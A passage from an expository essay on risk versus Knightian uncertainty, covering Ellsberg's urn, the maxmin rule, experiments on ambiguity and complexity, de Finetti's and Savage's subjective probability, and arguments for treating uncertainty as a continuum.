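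The two examples support different conclusions. The comparison with Mercury fits Shackle and Davidson well, since it concerns a future that people are still making. But bin Laden was either in the compound or not when the advisers met, and no later choice could change that. The advisers disagreed because their evidence was thin and they read it differently. If this is also radical uncertainty, then radical uncertainty doesn't require an open future, and its explanation must involve evidence. Forecasters do assign probabilities to questions like this, and we can check how well they do.

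In *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhide tries to modernise Knight while relying less on the openness of the future. He focuses on the doubt that comes from missing information about a one-off case, which he treats as a matter of degree, and asks how people justify acting in spite of it. The founder of a small firm can start with savings and a hunch, while a venture capital fund or a large company, with more money at stake, will want more evidence and a more persuasive story. This approach is easier to apply to real businesses than Shackle's theory, but it means accepting that the uncertainty lies in what people know, and that some of the missing information may turn up.

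### Whether Knight belongs on this side

People who believe in unmeasurable uncertainty usually claim Knight as a founder. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that this misreads him. On their account, Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse.

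Insurance can collapse through moral hazard, in which insured people take less care. A manufacturer with full insurance against the failure of a new factory would have little reason to run it well. Insurance can also collapse through adverse selection, in which people who know they are bad risks buy most of the policies, premiums rise, and the good risks leave. Neither requires the probabilities to be unknown. The manufacturer might know the exact odds of failure and still find no insurer, because the insurer lacks the manufacturer's information.

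If LeRoy and Singell are right, Knight's distinction is between contracts that markets can support and contracts they can't, and it gives no reason to think that some events lack probabilities. Keynes, Shackle and Davidson could still be right about the future, but they couldn't use Knight's distinction to support their view.

Knight's text gives their reading mixed support. He did say that business people estimate the probability that their own estimates are correct. But *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review 2010* (2010) quotes another of his remarks, that "practical difficulties may prevent insurance even where the risk is determinate". If insurability defines risk, a measurable but uninsurable risk should not exist.

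Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, accept that Knight's business people have subjective probabilities, but think his distinction concerns how they judge what might happen, which they must do before judging how likely it is. In the standard economic model of the used-car market, they point out, sellers know better than buyers which cars are "lemons", but everyone agrees on what a lemon is and that some of the cars are lemons. Under uncertainty, Langlois and Cosgel argue, people lack even these shared categories. An insurer and a householder can write a contract about a fire because both know what "the house burns down" means. When people can't specify the outcomes in advance, they rely on firms and put those with good judgement in charge.

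Langlois and Cosgel's interpretation makes Knightian uncertainty look more like an unknown unknown, and it probably reads too much into Knight's phrase about "classifying instances". Knight's manufacturer had too few similar cases to calculate a probability from, but he could list the possible outcomes, from ruin to a large profit. Their interpretation has better support in Knight's statement that profit disappears only if people know all the alternative possibilities as well as their probabilities.

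### Ellsberg's urn

LeRoy and Singell's "modern view" is that economists can treat everyone as having probabilities, whatever people say about their own ignorance. If so, people's choices should reflect those probabilities. In 1961 the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which many people's choices are inconsistent with any set of probabilities.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn. The first choice is between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. The second is between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. People usually prefer the bet with known odds both times, choosing red in the first case and black or yellow in the second.

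Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring red to black implies that

r > b

Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that

b + y > r + y

Subtracting y from both sides leaves b > r, which contradicts the first choice. So no probabilities fit both choices. Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so even a very risk-averse person who assigned probabilities would choose the bet more likely to win.

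The pattern violates Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle. In each choice, a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet the person takes, so by this principle yellow shouldn't affect the decision. Ellsberg reported that some people who knew the axiom kept to their choices after thinking them over. He took this as a reason to doubt that rationality requires following the axiom.

### The maxmin rule

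Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 a rule that permits Ellsberg's pattern. The person has a set C of probability distributions instead of just one. For each available act f, the person calculates the expected utility under every distribution in C and notes the lowest. The rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest:

choose f to maximise min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

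Here u is utility and E_p is the expected value under distribution p. For the urn, C might include every mix from 0 to 60 black balls. The table treats dollars as utility.

| Bet | Winning balls out of 90 | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 | $66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33.3 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $66.7 | $66.7 |

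Red beats black by 33.3 to 0, and black or yellow beats red or yellow by 66.7 to 33.3, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The lowest value for black comes from an urn with no black balls, and the lowest value for red or yellow comes from an urn with no yellow balls, but no single urn could lack both. The person judges each bet by the urn that is worst for it.

C can be narrower. Someone confident that the urn has between 20 and 40 black balls would value a bet on black at no less than $22.2 and a bet on red or yellow at no less than $55.6. This person would make the same choices but pay less to avoid the unknown odds.

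### Missing probabilities or hard problems

In experiments, people usually prefer known odds when the chance of winning is moderate. They often prefer the unknown odds when the chance is small or when the bet is about losses. The preference isn't universal even in the standard case. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes earlier data in which the researchers could not reject ordinary expected utility, with one subjective probability distribution, for a majority of subjects. Most of the others were significantly averse to ambiguity or drawn to it, or were pessimistic or optimistic. (Failing to reject a theory for someone is weaker than showing that the person follows it.)

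It is also unclear why some people avoid the unknown urn. They may be avoiding the missing probability, or they may find the urn harder to think about.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tried to separate these using four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black:

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- For urn 3, someone would draw one of eleven tickets numbered 0 to 10, and the number would be the number of red balls.
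- For urn 4, someone would draw one of two tickets, making the balls all red or all black.

Subjects bet on a colour in each urn. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars in the first experiment (104 subjects) and 20 dollars in the second (38 subjects). Before any draw, each subject named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. A computer then made a random offer, and the subject sold if the offer was higher than the named price. This gave subjects a reason to name their true price, since naming a higher one could only make them miss offers they would have liked.

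Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give one chance in two, though urns 3 and 4 involve two steps. Someone who multiplies the probabilities correctly, which economists call reducing a compound lottery, will price all three the same.

| Stakes | Urn 1: five of each | Urn 2: unknown | Urn 3: eleven tickets | Urn 4: two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 prize, mean price | $1.06 | $0.88 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| $20 prize, mean price | $8.37 | $6.66 | $7.25 | $7.74 |

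On average, then, people also put a lower price on the two-step urns, even though their odds were fully specified. Across both experiments, 114 of the 142 subjects priced urns 1 and 2 differently, and 113 of these also priced urns 1, 3 and 4, the three with known odds, unequally. Chance alone would have produced about 95, because most subjects priced those three urns unequally. The link is clearer among the 28 subjects who priced urns 1 and 2 the same. Of these, 22 also priced the three known urns equally, where chance would have produced between four and five.

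Halevy concluded that any theory that describes ambiguity aversion must also explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries. On a bold reading, his results suggest that Ellsberg's subjects reacted to the urn as they would to any two-step gamble, and did not mind the missing probabilities themselves.

One reason for caution is that 17 of the 22 consistent subjects priced every urn at exactly half the prize, which may reflect careful calculation or just a convenient round number. The association survived when Halevy removed them, but that left only five consistent subjects. Another reason is that the test required exactly equal prices, so a subject whose answers differed by a few cents would count as caring about ambiguity and as failing to reduce compound lotteries, even if the difference meant nothing.

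Later experiments found a looser connection between attitudes to ambiguity and to compound risk. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk*, found that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks to equivalent simple ones. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were still not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the students and policy makers tested reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the numbers were simple enough. Their attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were still related, and much more closely when the second layer of probability was subjective.

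*Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (2023) compares subjects with different levels of sophistication. Complexity explained part of the response to Ellsberg's urn, but only among the less sophisticated. The more sophisticated subjects were still averse to ambiguity, though without the strong link to compound risk. This is evidence against the idea that Ellsberg's pattern is only a failure to do sums.

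They may have a sensible reason unrelated to the missing odds, since whoever filled the urn knows what is in it. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that people may reasonably avoid a bet when they are the less informed party. In Chen's experiment, removing this difference while keeping the ambiguity made subjects prefer the ambiguous bet. If that result is general, much of what looks like a dislike of unknown odds is suspicion of the experimenter.

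### Lotteries without any risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) takes the argument from complexity further with an experiment on known odds. Participants saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. In the "lottery", the experimenter would open one box at random and pay out its contents. In the "mirror", the experimenter would pay the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 in this example. A mirror involves no risk, so paying more or less for it than its exact value is a mistake.

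People made much the same mistakes with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and they reversed this for losses. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, describes the same patterns. In the main experiment, with 184 subjects, this fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who made larger errors in one also tended to make larger errors in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that many apparent attitudes to risk are mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

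In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The remaining quarter mostly priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

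People who are confused can also appear to show the effect. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and most of the prices offered were higher, so someone answering at random will usually overvalue it. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% chance.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were there to train subjects, who improved as they went along. He also showed that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among subjects who made no errors, mean prices for mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation with lotteries remained. This shows that the critics' conclusion is too clear-cut, but it doesn't rule out random answering, which pulls means in the same direction and would make careless subjects look alike in both tasks. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because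 if people answer carelessly when a task is hard, Oprea can fairly call that an effect of complexity.

Follow-up experiments using simple choices between two options have not settled it. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, while Simonsohn cites one by Wu in which people treated the two very differently. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the same patterns but rejects Oprea's conclusion. He argues that Kahneman and Tversky had always regarded the patterns as irrational and traced them to general habits of perception, so complexity would help explain prospect theory rather than replace it.

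None of Oprea's lotteries had missing probabilities, so they bear on Ellsberg's urn only by analogy. They do show that it is risky to infer people's preferences from the prices they put on lotteries. The experiments that varied ambiguity directly are better evidence. They suggest that complexity explains some of the ambiguity aversion in some people, and that unknown odds also matter.

### Soares against maxmin

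People avoid unknown odds, but that doesn't show that they should. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares, who has written on decision theory for idealised reasoners, argues against the maxmin rule, starting with its reputation for caution. He describes a game with two boxes, each with drawers A and B. The player has Knightian uncertainty about which box is on the table and must choose a drawer.

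| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| **Box 2** | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average gain $5) | Gain $10 |

The worst case for both drawers is box 1, where A averages $3 and B pays $2. A maxmin player therefore picks A and almost certainly loses $1,000. Soares argues that the rule protects the player against one kind of uncertainty but lets them gamble freely with the rest.

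He is right that maxmin does not always lead to cautious choices. But the example treats dollars as utility, and anyone who does that will take some alarming gambles. A person with ordinary probabilities who thought box 1 more than five-sixths likely would also choose A. A maxmin player who hated losing $1,000 could give that loss a lower utility and choose B.

Soares recommends doing this. Suppose someone can either take $100 for certain or roll a thousand-sided die, paying $898 if it shows a one and otherwise receiving $101. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average. (Soares gives the difference as $1, which is the total over all thousand faces.) He would still take the sure $100, because the small chance of losing $898 outweighs the likely extra dollar. He thinks people should account for caution when they convert money into utility, and that this requires no new decision rule.

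This works for the die but not for Ellsberg's urn. With only two possible payoffs, $100 and nothing, no conversion of money into utility will produce the usual pattern. Soares has to say either that the pattern is a mistake or that the person believes something more about the situation. He allows for the second explanation when there really is an adversary. If whoever fills the urn can see the bet first and wants to keep the money, betting on black is foolish, and a person with ordinary probabilities will avoid it. He objects that maxmin players behave this way even after long experience with urns that nobody has rigged.

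Soares also gives the example of a tennis match that is already over. One player was far better than the other, but the bettor doesn't know which. If the bettor's set contains only the probabilities 0 and 1 that Anabel, one of the players, won, then in the worst case a bet on either player is certain to lose. Soares concludes that the bettor would refuse odds of a billion to one on a player of their choice.

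A defender of maxmin can answer that the bettor should toss a coin to choose the player. That wins half the time whoever won the match, so even the worst case is now a superb bet. The statistician Howard Raiffa had made the same point about Ellsberg's urn in 1961. If the urn has k black balls and the person bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, the chance of winning is

½ × k/90 + ½ × (60 − k)/90 = 1/3

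whatever k is. The coin has turned unknown odds into known ones.

But the bet is worth $33.3 to the maxmin player only before the coin lands. Afterwards, the player holds a plain bet on black or on yellow, either of which has a lowest expected value of zero. The player would therefore pay to avoid seeing the coin, which is odd, since information that one is free to ignore shouldn't do any harm. One reply is that the player should choose a whole plan before the toss and stick to it. That restores consistency, but it requires people to follow plans they would abandon if they applied their own rule again after the toss.

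### Imprecise probabilities without maxmin

Soares's deepest objection is that maxmin treats ignorance as part of the world. He argues that uncertainty is in the reasoner's model of the world, so there is no principled way to set aside part of it for special treatment. He agrees that people often have fuzzy credences and should expect surprises, but thinks ordinary probabilities can accommodate both.

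This counts against Shackle and Davidson if their case for an open future fails. It doesn't apply to many defenders of imprecise probability, who use a set of distributions to describe evidence. The evidence supports a credence very close to one half for the coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses. These philosophers say that it supports only a range, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.7, for the bent coin that nobody has tossed, and that anyone who picks 0.5 is claiming knowledge they lack.

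Defenders of credence ranges can point to a difference in how people choose. Suppose someone has no preference between winning $10 if the tested coin lands heads and winning $10 if the bent coin does. If both credences were exactly one half, adding ten cents to the second prize should make them prefer the second bet. Many people would still feel unable to rank the two. A credence range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the bent coin explains this, since its bet is then worth between $3.03 and $7.07 even with the extra ten cents, while the other is worth $5. A believer in precise credences can reply that the person hasn't worked out which bet is better. Defenders of ranges must also answer the argument that precise credences protect a bettor from certain loss.

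A range of this kind can narrow as tosses come in. Defended this way, Knightian uncertainty differs from risk in what the evidence supports, and one shades into the other, much as Knight's own categories do.

Someone can believe in such ranges without accepting maxmin. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that Knightian uncertainty is real, but warns of problems with the related maximin rule, under which regulators would try to eliminate the worst outcome they can imagine. The maximality rule is more permissive. It forbids an act only if some other available act has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. In Ellsberg's first choice, red is better if the urn has fewer than 30 black balls and black is better if it has more, so the rule allows either, and it permits the usual pattern of choices without requiring it.

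A rule this tolerant often fails to rank the options. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applies it to charity. The indirect effects of a donation may matter far more than the direct ones, and nobody has much idea what they are. If the range of reasonable probabilities for them is wide enough, neither of two charities will be better on every distribution in the set, and the rule will permit a donor to choose either, even when one does far more measurable good. Mogensen argues that many of the rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, are in tension with this rule.

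## The view that all uncertainty is degree of belief

Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage defined a person's probabilities through the bets that person would choose. Defenders of credence ranges hold that evidence is sometimes too thin to support a single probability, but under this definition a person with thin evidence still has one, even if it is badly founded. So Knight's manufacturer has a probability that the enlarged factory will fail, just as an insurer has a probability that a building will burn.

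### Probabilities from prices

De Finetti's method uses a ticket that pays S dollars if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a trader considers P dollars a fair price for the ticket, meaning she would as soon buy it as sell it. Her probability for the event is then

p = P/S

If someone thinks $40 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if copper is more expensive in twenty years, their probability that it will be is 0.4. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that this method covers one-off events, because de Finetti considered every event singular, including each throw of a die.

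The method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the trader, which is roughly true for small stakes. Ramsey, working independently in the 1920s, did without this assumption. He began with gambles on statements in which a person's credence is one half. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee but doesn't mind whether heads brings the tea and tails the coffee or the other way round, they must consider heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey used gambles like this one to build a scale of utility. Suppose that on this scale a bad result is worth 0, a middling one 6 and a good one 10. If the person is indifferent between the middling result for certain and a gamble that gives the good result if some statement is true and the bad one if it is false, their credence in the statement is (6 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 0.6.

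So far the trader can name any prices she likes. De Finetti required them to be coherent, which means that no combination of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. A combination that does is called a Dutch book.

Suppose the trader's fair price is $40 for the ticket on copper's price rising and $70 for a $100 ticket on its not rising. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $110. Exactly one of them will pay $100, so she loses $10 either way. If her prices had been $40 and $50, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $90, and she would have had to pay out $100. She is safe only if the two prices add up to $100. De Finetti proved more generally that a person's prices rule out a Dutch book exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

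Coherence requires very little knowledge of copper. Prices of $40 and $60 are coherent, but so are $1 and $99.

The argument also requires the trader to be willing to take either side of a bet at a single price. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls this a very strong assumption and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it. Someone whose credence in heads for a bent coin runs from 0.3 to 0.7 could pay at most $30 for a $100 ticket on either side, sell one for no less than $70, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Buying both tickets would cost at most $60 and bring in $100, while selling both would bring in at least $140 and cost $100. Credence ranges therefore don't expose anyone to a guaranteed loss. The Dutch book argument shows that if people have a single fair price for everything, those prices should behave like probabilities,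 but it doesn't show that people must have such prices.

### Savage's theorem

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of a book from 1954, started from preferences between acts, the rows of his table of acts and states, instead of prices. He proposed seven axioms about how a person ranks acts. In plain words, they are:

- **Complete ranking.** The person can compare any two acts, and someone who likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, likes f at least as much as h.
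- **Sure-thing principle.** If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states don't affect which act the person prefers.
- **Stable tastes.** Learning that an event has happened doesn't change which of two consequences the person prefers.
- **Stable bets.** The event on which a person would rather stake a prize doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- **Something at stake.** The person prefers at least one consequence to another.
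- **Small events.** If the person prefers one act to another, they can divide the world into events so improbable that changing an act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse the preference.
- **Dominance.** Someone who likes every possible consequence of g at least as much as the act f likes g at least as much as f. (This matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.)

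Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility. There is exactly one set of probabilities P, and one scale of utility u apart from the choice of its zero and unit, such that the person likes f at least as much as g exactly when

E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)]

with the expected values taken under P. The axioms say nothing about symmetrical dice or records of past cases. The probabilities come entirely from the person's preferences.

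To show how to find them, he gives the example of a man holding two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. Someone offers the man a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown one, he considers it more likely to be good. To put a number on that belief, suppose a coin is tossed ten times and the man considers all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. If he would rather have the dollar depend on the brown egg being good than on any set of 921 sequences, but would prefer a set of 922 to the egg, his probability that the egg is good lies between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, or about 0.90.

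Anyone who chooses consistently enough therefore has probabilities. But the theorem can't show that people do choose this way, and those who make the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn break the sure-thing principle. Savage was more interested in the axioms as advice, and said he used them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He admitted that he could not really refute someone who preferred to follow personal taste, and could only say that finding his own preferences inconsistent made him uncomfortable.

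The axiom that most directly excludes Knightian uncertainty is the complete ranking, which requires a person to be able to compare any two bets. Savage considered dropping it and guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration would tell. Later work on credence ranges has explored this option and produced usable rules, though they often leave acts unranked.

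### The rejection of Knight's distinction

Economists soon applied these ideas to Knight. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered the argument that probabilities are irrelevant to someone who can act only once, because they are long-run frequencies. He replied that the argument fails if probabilities are degrees of belief. Milton Friedman, who had studied under Knight and worked with Savage, went further and rejected Knight's distinction. SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* quotes his explanation, from the 1960s, for leaving it out: "I do not believe it is valid". He thought economists could treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability.

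Friedman's "as if" is a claim about behaviour, so evidence can count against it. Both sides have appealed to insurers. Subjectivists, who follow Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, point out that Lloyd's of London reportedly offered cover against someone's capturing the Loch Ness Monster, an event with no past cases. Keynes had already argued that such policies prove little, because different brokers quote different premiums on the same evidence. He was right that a premium tells us little about the insurer's estimate. An insurer who charges £5 for £100 of cover presumably thinks the chance of paying out is below 5%, but we can't tell how far below. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* also reports experiments in which insurers charged more when the odds of a loss were ambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with Friedman's claim unless something else, such as fear of a better-informed customer, explains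 the extra charge.

De Finetti was less strict than Friedman. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* draws on writings that few economists had read because they were in Italian. It finds that he rejected Knight's sharp distinction between risk and uncertainty but allowed that uncertainty comes in degrees. He thought the distinction could matter when people reasonably disagree about a probability.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who co-wrote the five-part list of things an analyst may be unsure about, has recently restated the subjectivist view for general readers in *Make Smarter Decisions in an Unpredictable World*. He again describes uncertainty as a relationship between a person and the outside world. To demonstrate this, he asks an audience for the probability that a coin will land heads, and people say 50%. He then tosses it, looks at the result, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate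 before giving the same answer. Nothing random remains, but only he knows the result. Sometimes the coin has two heads, so even the first answer depended on the audience's trust in him.

*Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, a Scientific American essay first published in December 2024, argues that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain has no true value to match, since it will either rain or not and no instrument measures the probability. The essay makes exceptions for the subatomic world and, more tentatively, for roulette wheels, gases and genetic inheritance, where large numbers of cases behave so regularly that one may speak of "the" probability. Knight's measurable cases are much like these exceptions, so the essay leaves some room for his view.

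### Aird's argument for a continuum

If probabilities are degrees of belief, Knight's distinction might still survive as a division between beliefs whose probabilities are known and beliefs whose probabilities are not. Aird (2020), in *Risk and uncertainty*, argues that it does not, drawing on the philosopher Dominic Roser. The argument has three premises:

1. A sharp line requires some probabilities that people can know with complete certainty, or some about which they can know nothing at all.
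2. Nobody should be completely certain of a probability.
3. Some evidence, however flimsy, essentially always bears on a question, and where it doesn't, people can use an "uninformative prior", a starting set of probabilities meant to favour no answer.

Aird concludes that there is only a continuum from badly grounded to well-grounded estimates. He tests his premises on examples that other writers had used to illustrate the distinction between risk and Knightian uncertainty, but he doesn't claim to prove those premises.

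The example for the premise about certainty is a fair die. Someone might have swapped it, wear might have made one face slightly more likely, or the thrower might have a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that people very rarely know probabilities with certainty. The premise is convincing for real objects, but its wording is awkward for a subjectivist, because if a probability is just a person's degree of belief, it isn't clear what the person could be uncertain about. The premise makes better sense as a claim that someone could always get new evidence about the die that would change their credence.

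Aird argues that some evidence always bears on a question. His example is the danger from a new virus, which other writers had offered as a case with no data. He asks whether the virus is more likely to kill between zero and one million people over the next twenty years, or between one trillion and one trillion plus one million. Everyone would pick the lower range, since the higher one exceeds the population of the Earth. Earlier viruses are also relevant, even if the new one is very different.

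This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know nothing about the virus. But it only ranks two possibilities, which Keynes accepted we could do, and does not help us judge whether the deaths will exceed 10,000.

Aird needs the uninformative prior for such cases, and these priors have an old problem. The simplest one spreads probability evenly over the possibilities, but the answer then depends on how one describes them. Suppose someone knows only that infections with a new virus double every two to four days. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it is under three days is 1/2. But one could also describe the virus by its doublings per day, which lie between 1/4 and 1/2. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance that the rate is above 1/3, which is the same event, is

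(1/2 − 1/3)/(1/2 − 1/4) = 2/3

The person has learned nothing between the two calculations. Aird quotes with approval a passage in which Roser makes the same complaint about assigning equal probabilities when evidence is missing. Roser's example is a 2001 paper in *Science* that treated several scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions as equally likely because the UN's climate panel had declined to give odds. Aird's own fallback is open to this objection. Perhaps some evidence about the virus favours one description over the other, but then the prior depends on that evidence and is no longer uninformative.

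The weakest premise is that a sharp line between risk and uncertainty requires people to be either certain of a probability or wholly ignorant. A defender of probability ranges can call a case risk when the evidence supports a single number, and uncertainty otherwise. Someone with a range from 0.3 to 0.7 is neither certain of a probability nor wholly ignorant, but clearly faces uncertainty under this definition. Aird suspects that Mogensen's worry about the indirect effects of charity depends on the kind of sharp line Aird rejects. But in the passage Aird cites, Mogensen describes evidence that doesn't justify precise probabilities, which is a weaker condition than knowing nothing.

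Aird could answer that real evidence never supports exactly one number, so almost everything counts as uncertainty on this definition, and the interesting question is how wide the range of supported numbers is. That seems right, and it supports a continuum from narrow ranges to wide ones. But one can accept that continuum without believing that a single credence is always enough.

Roser (2017), in *The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction*, relies less on where the line between risk and uncertainty falls. He accepts that people often lack well-supported probabilities, for example in climate policy, but argues that they should use weak ones when nothing better is available. In a passage quoted by Aird, he compares someone who discards a weak probability to a pilot with poor eyesight who shuts her eyes. He also argues that supposed alternatives such as maximin still rely on probabilities.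 The worst conceivable outcome of almost any climate policy includes human extinction, so defenders of maximin restrict it to "realistic" outcomes. Roser replies that "realistic" just means not highly improbable. This is a persuasive objection to maximin, but a rough judgement that something is not highly improbable still falls well short of a numerical probability.

### How one credence can register thin evidence

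Critics often complain that a single credence hides what Keynes called the weight of evidence. Someone may have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both the bent coin and a well-tested one, but new evidence would change the first credence more than the second. Philosophers call a credence *resilient* if new evidence would move it only a little.

Compare the bent coin that nobody has tossed with a coin that has landed heads in 99 of 198 tosses. Statisticians often describe beliefs about such coins with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the coin's possible chances of landing heads. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives a credence in heads of a/(a + b). After s heads and f tails, the credence becomes

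(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Beta(1,1) treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so someone might use it for the bent coin. Adding 99 heads and 99 tails gives Beta(100,100) for the other coin.

| | Bent coin, Beta(1,1) | Tested coin, Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads on the next toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence that the next five tosses will all be heads | 0.17 | 0.03 |
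| Credence in heads after five heads in five tosses | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 105/205 ≈ 0.51 |
| Value of seeing one toss before deciding whether to pay $50 for a $100 ticket on heads | $8.33 | $0.12 |

The difference affects choices even before anyone tosses the coins. A person with these beliefs would pay the same for a ticket on the next toss of either coin, but about five times as much for a ticket on five heads in a row with the bent one. They would also pay far more to watch a toss of the bent coin before deciding whether to buy a ticket than to watch a toss of the other. If the bent coin lands heads, their credence rises to 2/3, and the $50 ticket is then worth $16.67 more than it costs. If it lands tails, they don't buy. Each outcome has probability one half, so the information is worth $8.33.

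De Finetti showed that someone who denies that objective chances exist can still consistently spread credence over a coin's possible chances. Suppose a person's credence in any series of heads and tails, however long, depends only on how many of each it contains, not on their order. De Finetti proved that this person's credences will be exactly those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads. Spiegelhalter concludes that probability probably doesn't exist in the everyday world but that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that de Finetti saw probability as the logic that coherent beliefs have to follow, not as a useful fiction.

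A believer in single credences can appeal to resilience to answer the complaint that one number can't reflect the amount of evidence, but resilience doesn't determine which prior to start from. Someone who suspects that bent coins are usually nearly fair might begin with Beta(10,10) and have a credence of 0.60 in heads after seeing five heads. Someone who suspects that they strongly favour one side might begin with Beta(½,½) and reach 0.92. Before seeing any tosses, both had a credence of 0.5. A defender of ranges would keep all the reasonable priors and report everything from 0.60 to 0.92. A believer in single credences has to pick one prior, and the choice makes a large difference with so little evidence, though it would hardly matter with the tested coin.

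### Savage's small worlds

A more serious objection comes from Savage's own book. His theorem requires a list of possible states of the world, each described without leaving out anything relevant. This is manageable for a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl of five good ones. The egg is either good or rotten, and if the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage doubles the number of states to four. But taken to its logical extreme, the method would require people to choose one plan for the rest of their lives, covering every contingency in detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way was beyond human power.

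Savage therefore applied the theory to what he called small worlds, simplified problems in which a person really can consider the possible consequences of every option before choosing. He could not give general rules for selecting these small worlds and thought the selection might be a matter of judgement and experience.

Choosing a small world badly can distort the probabilities themselves. Savage discusses a man named Jones who is thinking of buying a convertible. Suppose Jones considers a fine summer and a wet one equally likely, but a convertible is worth twice as much to him in a fine summer. An analyst who offers him tickets that pay a convertible, and who treats "a convertible" as one fixed prize, will infer that his probability of a fine summer is

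(½ × 2)/(½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 2/3

Jones's choices may satisfy every axiom, so the analyst could not tell from them that anything was wrong. Describing the consequences more fully, for instance as driving with the roof down in July, fixes the problem but makes the world larger. Savage gave a mathematical condition under which a small world yields the right probabilities, but he found it unsatisfactory because checking it seemed to require taking the complete world "much too seriously".

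Binmore thinks later economists forgot these limits. He compares them to people who measure triangles on a flat floor and conclude that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, which is false for large triangles on the surface of the Earth. On his reading, Savage expected people to begin with gut feelings, work out what they would believe after every possible piece of news, and revise until all these beliefs were consistent. The axioms apply only after that. In a large world nobody can finish this work, so people may learn from news that they had overlooked something in their earlier beliefs.

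Suppose a detective's credence that the butler is the murderer is 0.3, with 0.2 for the cook and 0.5 for the guests. If an alibi clears the guests, Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, scales up the other two in proportion, to 0.6 and 0.4, so the butler remains the main suspect. But suppose the detective now realises that, if the guests are innocent, the murderer must have come through the pantry, to which only the cook had a key. She already knew about the key but had never worked out what it implied. It would be foolish to keep suspecting the butler just because the rule gave him the higher credence. A detective with unlimited time would have noticed the implication beforehand and started with different credences.

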